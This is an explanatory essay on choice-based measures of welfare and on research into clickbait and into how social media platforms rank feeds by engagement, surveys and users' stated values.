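Signing up for a penalty is evidence of a real conflict only if the penalty offers no other help. Becker and Murphy point out that a rational addict might attend a smoking clinic to make quitting less painful, so attendance alone does not show a weak will. But a rational addict has no use for a penalty that does nothing except punish her, because she already follows the plan she thinks best. The choice should also be private, since a hypocrite might sign up for a penalty in front of her friends.

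### Keeping choice as the standard but discarding some choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel proposed a compromise in which, roughly, option *x* is better for a person than option *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available (written *x P\* y*). The rule applies only to choices that an economist has accepted as a guide to welfare, and it leaves open any question on which those choices conflict.

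For example, an office worker who orders lunch the day before prefers salad to soup and soup to a burger. At the counter, she prefers the burger to salad and salad to soup. She never chooses soup when she could have salad, so salad is better for her than soup. But the rule doesn't rank salad against the burger. Similarly, if someone values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on how the seller presents it, Bernheim would conclude only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

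The rule never overrules choice and never ranks options in a circle, but it gives no answer about the burger, where guidance would be most useful. To get an answer, an economist has to discard some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those made when a person misperceived her options. She may have overlooked or forgotten something, predicted the consequences wrongly, or been slow to learn from experience. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, even though they don't want to be hit.

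They treat some addictive choices in the same way. Citing neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for predicting rewards malfunction when the user encounters things associated with the drug. They would therefore ignore what an addict chooses near such cues and go by her other choices, including restrictions she accepted in advance. They use the brain evidence to help decide which choices to count, but still measure welfare by choices.

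Critics can object that deciding what counts as a distortion requires a value judgement. Bernheim tries to avoid this by discarding only choices that rest on a misunderstanding. He accepts that people can be wrong about which option will get them what they want, but he sees no objective basis for saying that they want the wrong things.

That works for the pedestrians, but not for the burger. The office worker knows what both meals contain, and she may change her mind because she is hungry or because she can smell the grill. Bernheim and Rangel hold that hunger affects what is good for a person, so choices made when hungry still count, but exposure to a drug cue can be a reason to discard a choice. Brain research may show how a craving arises, but someone still has to decide whether it is more like hunger or looking the wrong way.

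Bernheim and Rangel accept that we cannot tell from choices alone whether the worker's advance order or her order at the counter is the better guide. She may judge more clearly when she is away from temptation, or she may appreciate the burger properly only when it is in front of her. Asking her which choice should count doesn't help, because she would have to answer in advance, and so from the planner's point of view. Counting how often she takes each view doesn't help either, because she takes the planner's view on more dates but may make more of her actual decisions at the counter.

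The objection is correct, but it does not make the method useless. An economist can calculate the result with and without the disputed choices to show how much they affect it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* makes the more radical objection that the whole search for undistorted preferences relies on a mistaken picture of a rational self trapped inside a faulty mind.

### Five tests

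The father could look for five kinds of evidence, none of which depends on his own opinion of video games. If he finds none of it, he probably just dislikes his son's hobby.

He could find out whether his son would pay for a limit on his playing time, or at least accept a free one. If the son does either in private, he probably expects to play more than he wants to. But people also restrict their options for other reasons. Someone might cross the road to avoid a charity collector because refusing would make her feel guilty, even though she isn't tempted to give. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) found in a laboratory experiment and surveys that such emotions can make choices between sets of options a misleading measure of welfare.

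Refusing a limit is harder to interpret. The son may have no conflict or may not be aware of one, but he may also want to keep his options open. Take the snacker with a *β* of 0.5, who values the snack at −2 the day before, so a lock on the cupboard is worth 2 to her. Suppose she misses lunch one day in five, and the snack would then give her 30 units of pleasure instead of 6. With the lock, she would lose 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10 on such a day. On average the lock is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so she turns it down, even though without it she would break her plan on the other four days.

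Another test is whether the son chooses differently in advance. On Wednesday he could set a binding limit for one Saturday, and his father could compare that limit with how long he plays on a Saturday without one. If the weather explains the difference, he should sometimes play more than planned and sometimes less. If he nearly always plays more, that suggests he is giving in to temptation or habitually underestimates how much he will enjoy the game. The test cannot show whether the Wednesday or the Saturday choice deserves more weight. His opinion on Sunday is useful but not neutral, because by then the fun is over and he still has homework to do.

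New information can also change a choice. Bernheim imagines a woman who prefers apples to pears but picks the box of pears because she misremembers it as containing bananas, her favourite. If she would switch after looking inside, her first choice was based on a factual mistake. The son might cut down after learning that he plays 30 hours a week rather than the 15 he had guessed. If he carries on, he may be content, but he may also disbelieve the figure, lack self-control or be afraid of losing his friends. A change in behaviour isn't conclusive either, since an alarming message can frighten people as well as inform them. The fall in smoking after 1964 is good evidence that health information mattered, but it doesn't show that those who kept smoking were content to do so.

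To detect a collective trap like that of the hockey players, the father would have to ask whether his son would prefer that he and all his friends stopped. The question should go to people who take part, because a non-player who wants a game banned may just dislike it. It also helps to ask whether they would stop alone, since someone who would stop only if everyone else did may have excellent self-control. Even if most of them favoured stopping, that would not show that the minority are in conflict with their own values.

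Finally, the son might be more satisfied after playing less for a while. The timing matters because giving up a habit can be unpleasant at first, even if the person is glad of it later. People can also be pleased with something they did not choose. Kreitner describes a diner who orders chicken, gets steak by mistake and enjoys it more than she would have enjoyed chicken. Her enjoyment shows that she predicted her own pleasure badly, but her order did not conflict with her values. A person can also follow her values and enjoy herself less. In an example Fanciullo discusses in *On Sense and Preference*, Jill would rather have wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober.

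Satisfaction scores can also mislead because people may change how they use the scale. Bernheim discusses patients with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. They report being about as happy as other people, yet many would pay large sums to have it reversed. Their answers may reflect a new idea of what is normal, or a reluctance to admit to being sad. The father should therefore ask his son how he feels after a month of playing less, but also let him choose whether to go back to playing as much as before.

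## Why does clickbait work, and what happened when platforms tried to reduce it?

A reader, like a used-car buyer, has to choose before she can judge quality. She sees only a headline and perhaps a picture before opening an article, and the publisher earns its advertising money when the page loads, whatever she thinks of the article afterwards.

Suppose two websites cover the same story, and a social media feed shows each headline to 10,000 people.

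| | Headline that leaves out the main fact | Headline that states it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 | 120 |
| Readers glad they clicked | 50 | 90 |
| Readers who felt cheated | 150 | 30 |

A feed that ranks by clicks puts the first headline on top, even though the second pleased more readers and wasted far fewer people's time. This gives the owner of the second website a reason to copy the first.

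### The curiosity gap

In 1994 the psychologist George Loewenstein described curiosity as "a form of cognitively induced deprivation", which people feel when they notice a gap in what they know. *Te Ahorré Un Click* ("I saved you a click"), a 2025 paper on Spanish news, uses this idea to define clickbait as a headline whose writer deliberately leaves out information to make readers curious enough to click.

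Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, became famous for such headlines. In one early success, its founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...". The video drew 17 million views, according to *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025). The new caption makes readers wonder what the women got but doesn't tell them.

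Leaving out more information does not always make people more curious. In trivia experiments, people were most curious about an answer when they were about half sure they knew it. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected nine results from earlier studies that compared curiosity headlines with plain summaries. Two favoured the curiosity headline, three favoured the summary and four showed no clear difference.

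They suspected that the answer depended on how vague the headlines already were. They scored the words in Upworthy's headlines for concreteness on a scale up to 5, on which "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, and analysed 8,977 of the site's own tests. More concrete headlines got more clicks in the vaguest 9% of tests, while vaguer ones got more clicks in the most concrete 51%. Even where headlines were most concrete, the difference was modest, with predicted click rates of 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one. Upworthy's visitors may also have liked vague headlines more than most people do.

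People enjoy detective stories because they are curious, so curiosity is not in itself a lapse. *Urges now, interests later* (Dan, Leshkowitz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that curiosity combines a fairly stable interest with a "hot" urge that rises and fades quickly. A headline that works mainly through the urge is like the snack in the present-bias example, because the reader wants the answer now but would not have looked it up an hour later.

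Missing information can also harm people who never click. In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) varied how freelance writers were rewarded for summarising scientific findings, then showed the summaries to other people. Writers with an incentive to attract attention included less information but made no more factual errors. Readers who were interested enough to look further ended up knowing more, but the majority, who did not, knew less and held more biased beliefs. Click counts miss this harm because they include only the readers who looked further. Still, in UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*, Serra-Garcia warns against concluding simply that "clickbait is bad", because people learn nothing from an article that fails to get their attention.

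### Do negative headlines get more clicks?

Upworthy tested its headlines by showing different versions to randomly chosen visitors and counting the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used these records to measure the effect of negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful" on clicks. After filtering, the data included 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, which visitors had seen 205 million times. Each test compared headlines for the same story, so the difference in clicks could not come from the news itself.

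In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so a negative word brought in about three more clicks for every 10,000 times people saw the headline. That difference is negligible to a reader, but it could matter to a publisher choosing among dozens of headlines a day.

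Words linked to sadness raised clicks, as Robertson and colleagues had predicted, but words linked to fear lowered them and words linked to anger had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more for what people share in public than for what they read in private. They also stress that they measured clicks, not how readers felt, so a preference for negative headlines is not evidence of regret.

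Upworthy replied that the data were ten years old, that the effects were modest and that a negative word does not make a headline negative. The age of the data is a fair concern, since Robertson and colleagues found that click rates fell as Upworthy's style lost its novelty. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that a caching problem had probably spoiled the randomisation in 22% of the tests. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

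Whom a headline is negative about seems to affect clicks more than how many negative words it contains. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Negativity about groups the readers did not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about their own groups.

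Upworthy may not be typical, however. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms and reports no average effect of negative wording. The effect varied widely across platforms, apparently because their audiences differ. In follow-up experiments, people looking for credible news took negative wording as a sign of manipulation and avoided it, while people looking for enjoyment sometimes liked it. This is the best evidence on how negative wording works in general, and it suggests that the Upworthy result holds only for some audiences.

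Other kinds of engagement follow different patterns. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, and about as many shares. But *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that people share negative articles more, though how much more depends on the site and the platform. Neither study randomly assigned negativity, so other differences between the stories may partly explain both results.

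Some features that attract clicks are good for readers. In an experiment reported in *Reading dies in complexity*, people were much more likely to choose a simply worded version of a *Washington Post* headline than a complicated one. A publisher that simplifies its headlines to get more traffic is not deceiving readers.

### The news people say they want

Researchers have often compared the news readers open with some idea of what they ought to open. In *The news gap*, Boczkowski and Mitchelstein analysed more than 50,000 stories on 20 news sites in seven countries. Journalists favoured politics, economics and international affairs, while readers preferred sport, crime and entertainment. An article in Communications of the ACM puts the gap at 20 percentage points in Western Europe and 19 in Latin America. Northwestern University (2013) describes a day when the most viewed story on the site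 of *Der Tagesspiegel*, a leading German newspaper, was about the resignation of a football club's manager.

This gap is between readers and editors, so it does not show that readers are acting against their own values. An editor who deplores the football story is like the father who dislikes video games. Boczkowski and Mitchelstein also found that the gap narrows during elections and government crises, so many readers may be following politics when they think it matters and ignoring it otherwise.

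A better comparison would use what readers say they want. In a poll reported in Axios' *A nation of news consumption hypocrites*, people most often wanted more news about health care, which ranked only seventh in traffic. Only 5% wanted more sport, which ranked third. But someone who reads the football pages every day and doesn't want more of them isn't a hypocrite, because she may already have enough.

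In a laboratory study, Marc Trussler and Stuart Soroka compared the political news people chose with the news they said they preferred (*Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, 2014). Volunteers chose stories to read, believing that the researchers were studying their eye movements, and later answered questions about the kind of news they liked. They tended to choose negative stories whatever they said they preferred. This tendency was stronger among people interested in politics, who also favoured stories about strategy and who was winning.

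Later work partly supports this result. In a Czech experiment, Hrbková and Chytilek found a similar bias towards negative political news, but not the expected preference for news about politicians' private lives. *The Paradox of Consumer Demand for Under-informative News*, an experiment with 2,101 Americans, suggests that coverage of conflict and opinion polls appeals to a narrow group and does little to attract anyone else. An editor who looks only at total clicks could mistake this group's habits for what the public wants.

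None of these studies asked people whether they were glad to have read the stories they chose. Gui, Shanahan and Tsay-Vogel (2021), in *Theorizing inconsistent media selection in the digital environment*, count a choice as inconsistent only if a person puts immediate gratification ahead of her long-term preferences and afterwards thinks it was a bad choice. Participants who said they wanted good news but picked bad news may have been flattering themselves in the survey, or they may have thought the bad news was more important.

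### Facebook looks at what happens after the click

Facebook had evidence that its users disliked headlines that played on their curiosity, even though they clicked on them. In August 2014 it reported a survey in which people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article 80% of the time. It announced that its ranking would take into account how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link, and how the number of clicks compared with the number of people who then shared or discussed the post. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes these two signals as early corrections for clickbait.

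In the example of the two headlines, measuring time spent after a click favors the better one. Suppose satisfied readers stay for two minutes and disappointed ones leave after ten seconds. The average visit is then about 38 seconds for the headline that leaves out the main fact and 93 seconds for the one that states it. But the publisher of the headline without the main fact can respond by spreading its article over ten slow pages. If the disappointed readers now spend 90 seconds looking for that fact, the average visit rises to 98 seconds and this headline scores higher again, even though its readers are worse off than before.

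The sharing signal has a different weakness, because people may be glad to have read an article about haemorrhoids or debt and still not share it with friends.

In 2016 Facebook added a classifier, a program that learned from examples to recognise clickbait headlines. Facebook's staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines according to whether they withheld information or misled readers about the article. Facebook then ranked posts lower if they came from pages or websites that often used clickbait headlines. Stray and colleagues say that classifiers like this have reduced clickbait more effectively than hand-designed signals, because they draw on many more human judgements. But they detect only what the labellers had in mind, so companies deal with one problem at a time, usually after it has become widespread.

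Publishers widely used curiosity headlines until Facebook began showing them to fewer people, according to Aubin Le Quéré and Matias. But over the past 20 years, English-language headlines have become longer, more negative and more like clickbait, according to a study of about 40 million of them described in Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. This happened at both high-quality and low-quality outlets, perhaps because of stronger competition.

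### YouTube moves from views to watch time and surveys

YouTube had the same problem with thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise videos. When it ranked videos by views, a viewer who left in disgust after five seconds counted as much as one who watched to the end. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching. It later said that views immediately dropped by 20%, and that it accepted the drop because it thought viewers were getting more out of the site.

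Ranking by watch time penalises misleading thumbnails, but it rewards anything that keeps people watching, including videos that, like potato chips, are hard to stop consuming. Stray and colleagues cite the move from clicks to watch time as an example of how fixing one problem can create another that is harder to measure. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, argue that ranking by watch time still relies on revealed preference.

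YouTube then started asking viewers to give videos they had watched one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the rating was four or five. Most people never see or answer such a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings. This is an improvement because it includes the viewer's own judgement after watching. But viewers still rate one video at a time, and a person can give each of 20 videos five stars and still regret having watched so many. Sgarro and Ramachandran add that people can give quick satisfaction ratings without any reflection, and that those who are used to poor service may rate it highly.

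### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the site would promote "meaningful social interactions", even though he expected people to spend less time on it as a result. He justified this by saying that interacting with friends and family was good for people's well-being, while passively reading articles or watching videos might not be.

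To put this into practice, Facebook mainly counted comments, reactions and reshares. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how close the people were to each other.

The points did not depend on whether an interaction was friendly. Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes and four long messages of congratulation, for a score of 100 + 4 × 30 = 220. A post accusing a local politician of corruption gets ten likes, ten angry emojis and ten long, hostile comments. Its score is 10 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 360, so Facebook would show it to more people.

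The *Journal* reported that Facebook's own researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread further after the ranking change. One Polish party told the company that the change had led it to shift its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had existed long before.

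The party's account shows how its staff understood their incentives, but not how much anger increased on Facebook overall. Talaga and colleagues found that negative posts by news organisations got fewer comments than others between 2020 and 2024, which complicates the story. However, their data start two years after the change, and their negative posts include sad news, such as a report about an earthquake, that doesn't provoke arguments.

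A later adjustment provides better evidence. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with many angry emojis were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. When the company cut the points a post earned for an angry emoji to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were no less active than before. In this case at least, the points had been helping to spread material that nobody would consider a meaningful interaction.

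A correction with a good goal still has the faults of the measure it relies on. Zuckerberg's aim was close to what many users would endorse on reflection, but a comment is evidence of a meaningful interaction only if people mostly comment on posts they are glad to have seen. Once publishers know that comments count, they have a reason to write posts that provoke comments, which makes comments weaker evidence. Facebook could have checked whether the change worked by asking users if their well-being had improved. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that it had published no such results.

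### Recent policy and machine-written headlines

In 2021 Facebook began to show less political content and to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking it. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, reversed course and said it would rank political posts from accounts that people follow much like any other post, using signals such as likes and views. YouTube took a more direct approach in December 2024, when it announced that it would remove videos in India whose titles or thumbnails promised something the video did not contain, especially about current events. This rule can catch false promises, which click counts cannot detect, but it does not cover accurate headlines that withhold the interesting part.

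AI has made it much easier to predict which headlines will attract clicks. Upworthy's editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story and then test the best ones on real visitors. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, gave a small language model pairs of Upworthy headlines in which one had clearly attracted more clicks. When they asked the model which it would click on, it picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After they trained it on the results of earlier tests, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model without this training, was right 72.1% of the time.

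The untrained model favoured headlines with question marks, which in fact got fewer clicks. In one pair, it chose a headline that named Batman and ended in a question, but readers had clicked more than four times as often on "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree". Training on clicks taught the model which headlines readers choose, but not whether they were glad afterwards. Jung and An tested only predictions, but a publisher could use one model to write thousands of headlines and another to pick the one likely to get the most clicks, without showing any to a reader. The trained model's advantage may not carry over to every setting. When the models were also given a reader's past clicks, it predicted her news choices no better than an untrained commercial model.

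The same technology can also reduce clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) uses two scoring models to steer a language model as it rewrites a headline, one towards wording that attracts readers and the other away from clickbait. To train the scoring models, Aperstein and colleagues had a language model turn neutral headlines from real news into clickbait using a fixed list of tactics. How well the method avoids clickbait therefore depends on how closely these artificial examples match what real publishers do, and clickbait that uses a tactic not on the list could pass as an attractive headline.

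## Do feeds ranked by what users value serve them better?

A platform can ask people what they value and rank posts by the answers, rather than infer it from their clicks and comments. It can also ask them later whether a ranking helped them, as Facebook did privately after its 2018 change. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal survey of 100,000 people. General well-being did not differ between users who had the new ranking and users who had gone without it for six months.

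A ranking based on what people say they value might serve them better than one based on comment counts. Testing this means measuring what people see under each ranking, how they feel afterwards, what they do and whether they come back. Researchers have mostly measured these separately, and large changes in what people see have often come with little change in how they feel or behave.

### The tweets people wanted

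*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with what its users said they wanted. The 806 American participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

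The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 each. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations moves a typical case above about 68% of the others, and a shift of 0.24 moves it above about 59%. Of the political tweets that Twitter picked, 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38% in the date-ordered list.

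Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets (0.27) and thought worse of their political opponents (0.17), but they also felt a little happier (0.12). Overall, they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest ones (0.06). They preferred the latest tweets only when the tweets were political (0.18). For political tweets, then, the study found a conflict between engagement and stated preference, but it found no sign of one across the feed as a whole.

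Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want to see them. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring of her roughly 20 tweets, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and its tweets had left readers happier.

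However, nobody used this feed. Its effects on readers are averages of what people reported while judging single tweets in a mixed list. These averages can't show whether anyone would return to such a feed or feel better after a month of using it. A real platform would also have to predict most of the answers rather than ask for them. A quick yes or no is also only a stated preference, and someone may say no to an upsetting report that, on reflection, she thinks she ought to read.

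Twitter's choice of tweets may also have reflected more than its users' habits. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the data for 376 participants, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Tweets from Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company, appeared in the ranked lists of 179 participants and the date-ordered lists of 94. The ranking also gave more visibility to accounts he replied to or retweeted, and to accounts that posted agitating material. Users who disliked the political tweets in their feeds may therefore have been objecting partly to Musk's prominence.

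### Personal values and the posts X promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about people's general values instead of their opinions of single posts. They recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024 and measured how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts, and the researchers worked out which values made X more likely to promote a post from an account the user followed.

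X tended to promote posts about following rules, tradition and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and nature. Epstein and colleagues compared X's ranking of these values with users' own using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Users' own values compared with the values in | Democrats | Republicans |
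|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Posts that X promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts and liked and reposted posts that roughly matched their values, but the posts X promoted conflicted slightly with those values on average (−0.15 for all users). Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause this, because people often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

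Suppose X predicts that a user will like 10% of posts about protecting nature and reply to 1%. It predicts that she will like only 2% of posts about obeying rules but reply to 5%, usually to object. X gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like, so on likes and replies alone, a nature post scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37 and a post about rules scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.05 = 1.37. X therefore shows her the post about rules, and if she replies, it has more evidence that she will reply to the next one.

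This explanation fits the data, but it rests on only about 65 replies, or 6.8% of the 961 engagements that Epstein and colleagues could analyse. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The party difference is better supported. In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so X may not have worked against Republicans' values at all. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes too far in saying that people engage more with posts they disagree with, since people were more likely to like and repost posts they agreed with.

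People also may not want to read every post that expresses their values, and a person who cares most about nature may still want news about crime in her street. The correlations show that X promoted values its users ranked low, which is weaker evidence of a bad feed than users saying they did not want the posts.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get attention). According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said X had since multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, which had cut ragebait about tenfold. If he is right, X removed much of the problem without asking users what they value.

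Some of the same researchers have built a feed that lets users choose which values to prioritize. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), users move sliders for any of the 19 values, and a language model scores posts so that those expressing the chosen values rise to the top. The new order was almost unrelated to X's. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.06, which means the two feeds put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time.

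Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as evidence that current rankings ignore what users value. But X's ranking also responds to topics, friendships and much else, so a feed sorted by values alone would probably look very different from X's even if users liked X's order. It is more telling that people could recognise the feed they had asked for, picking it out 72.6% of the time when they had set one value and 61.5% when they had set several, both better than chance. But recognising a feed doesn't show that people are better off with it, and they recognised it less often when they had set several values, which is the more realistic case.

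### Feeds that people used for weeks

William Brady and colleagues (2026) could test complete feeds because the social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own rankings. Their study in *Nature* followed 2,000 American users for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Each participant got one of three feeds at random. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another put the newest first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", showed fewer posts from people who post constantly, fewer toxic posts and more posts that might lead to constructive discussion.

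Compared with the newest-first feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly.

The diversified feed reduced toxic and outraged posts and gave users a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This is good evidence that people do not need outrage to enjoy a social network, at least on a site whose users lean left. It is weaker evidence for ranking by users' values, because the researchers decided which posts to demote without asking participants what they wanted.

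Experiments with simulated feeds suggest that engagement ranking could eventually change people's behaviour by changing their beliefs about others. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments, with 7,295 participants, in which engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that flattered the reader's own side. Participants overestimated how normal such posts were and said they would post more of them. Real users on Bluesky showed no such change over eight weeks, which is a reason to be cautious about stated intentions.

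In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether posts can change how people feel about political opponents. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes either down or up in the X feeds of 1,256 people. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. Milli and colleagues add that moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much users liked and shared posts.

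*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of recommending by people's own ideals. In the study, 6,488 people received personalised recommendations based either on what they actually preferred or on what they would ideally prefer. People given the "ideal" recommendations clicked on them somewhat less, but they felt better off, thought their time was better spent, were willing to pay more for the service and said they would be more likely to use it again. This is what we would expect if clicks partly reflect temptation. However, the benefits are self-reported, and people may feel obliged to say that time spent on their ideals was well spent.

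Experiments that switch off an existing algorithm may miss some of its effects, because those effects can last after it is off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). Those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more and shifted towards more conservative opinions, while moving the other way had little effect. The shift is not in itself a harm. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

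| Experiment | Length | What people saw | What they felt or believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, engagement against newest first (Northwestern University) | 8 weeks | 37% to nearly 80% more outrage and political content | Saw their network as more hostile to the other party | No significant change |
| X, fewer hostile posts against the usual feed (Piccardi and colleagues) | 10 days | Hostile posts lower in the feed | About 2 points in 100 warmer towards the other party | Liked and shared as much |
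| X, algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | More conservative posts | More conservative opinions | Engaged more |
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm switched off (Cunningham and colleagues) | 3 months | More posts from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation | Spent 20% and 10% less time |

Changing how a feed is ranked affects what people see much more than how they feel. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even big ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would take a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Researchers need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, so an experiment that divides 2,000 people among three feeds could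 easily miss it.

A tiny average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. A feed full of diet videos may not affect most users but seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. Experiments on individual users also cannot measure how a ranking changes what publishers and politicians write, because everyone in the experiment draws on the same stock of posts. The small effects therefore do not prove that feeds are harmless, but nobody has shown that reranking makes users in general much happier.

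Specific problems seem easier to fix. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it hard to raise teenagers' general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of feeling worse by comparison with others fell by 2%, but well-being did not change.

### Engagement now or users later

Companies have a commercial reason to consider retention (whether people come back) as well as engagement. Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions to compare what they knew about engagement and retention. Much of their evidence comes from company staff or leaked documents, so outsiders cannot check all of it, but it covers far longer periods than academic experiments.

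Ranking feeds by engagement helps platforms keep users. When platforms left some users with a roughly chronological feed, those users spent less time on the site and were less likely to return, even after months or years. But this comparison provides little evidence about feeds ranked by what users value, since hardly anyone, on reflection, wants to see whatever was posted last. It also doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feeds filter out much low-quality material. When Facebook and Instagram switched users to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

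The trade-off appears when a platform also gives weight to quality. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead demoted videos it classed as trashy or like tabloid news. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above the comparison group's.

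A short test would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, when clickbait still performs better. The delay fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which content that is hard to stop consuming makes visits longer but eventually leads people to stop visiting.

To learn what people want, many platforms ask them about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys in ranking, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls their use across the industry "far from pervasive". Like YouTube, platforms have to predict most of the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers.

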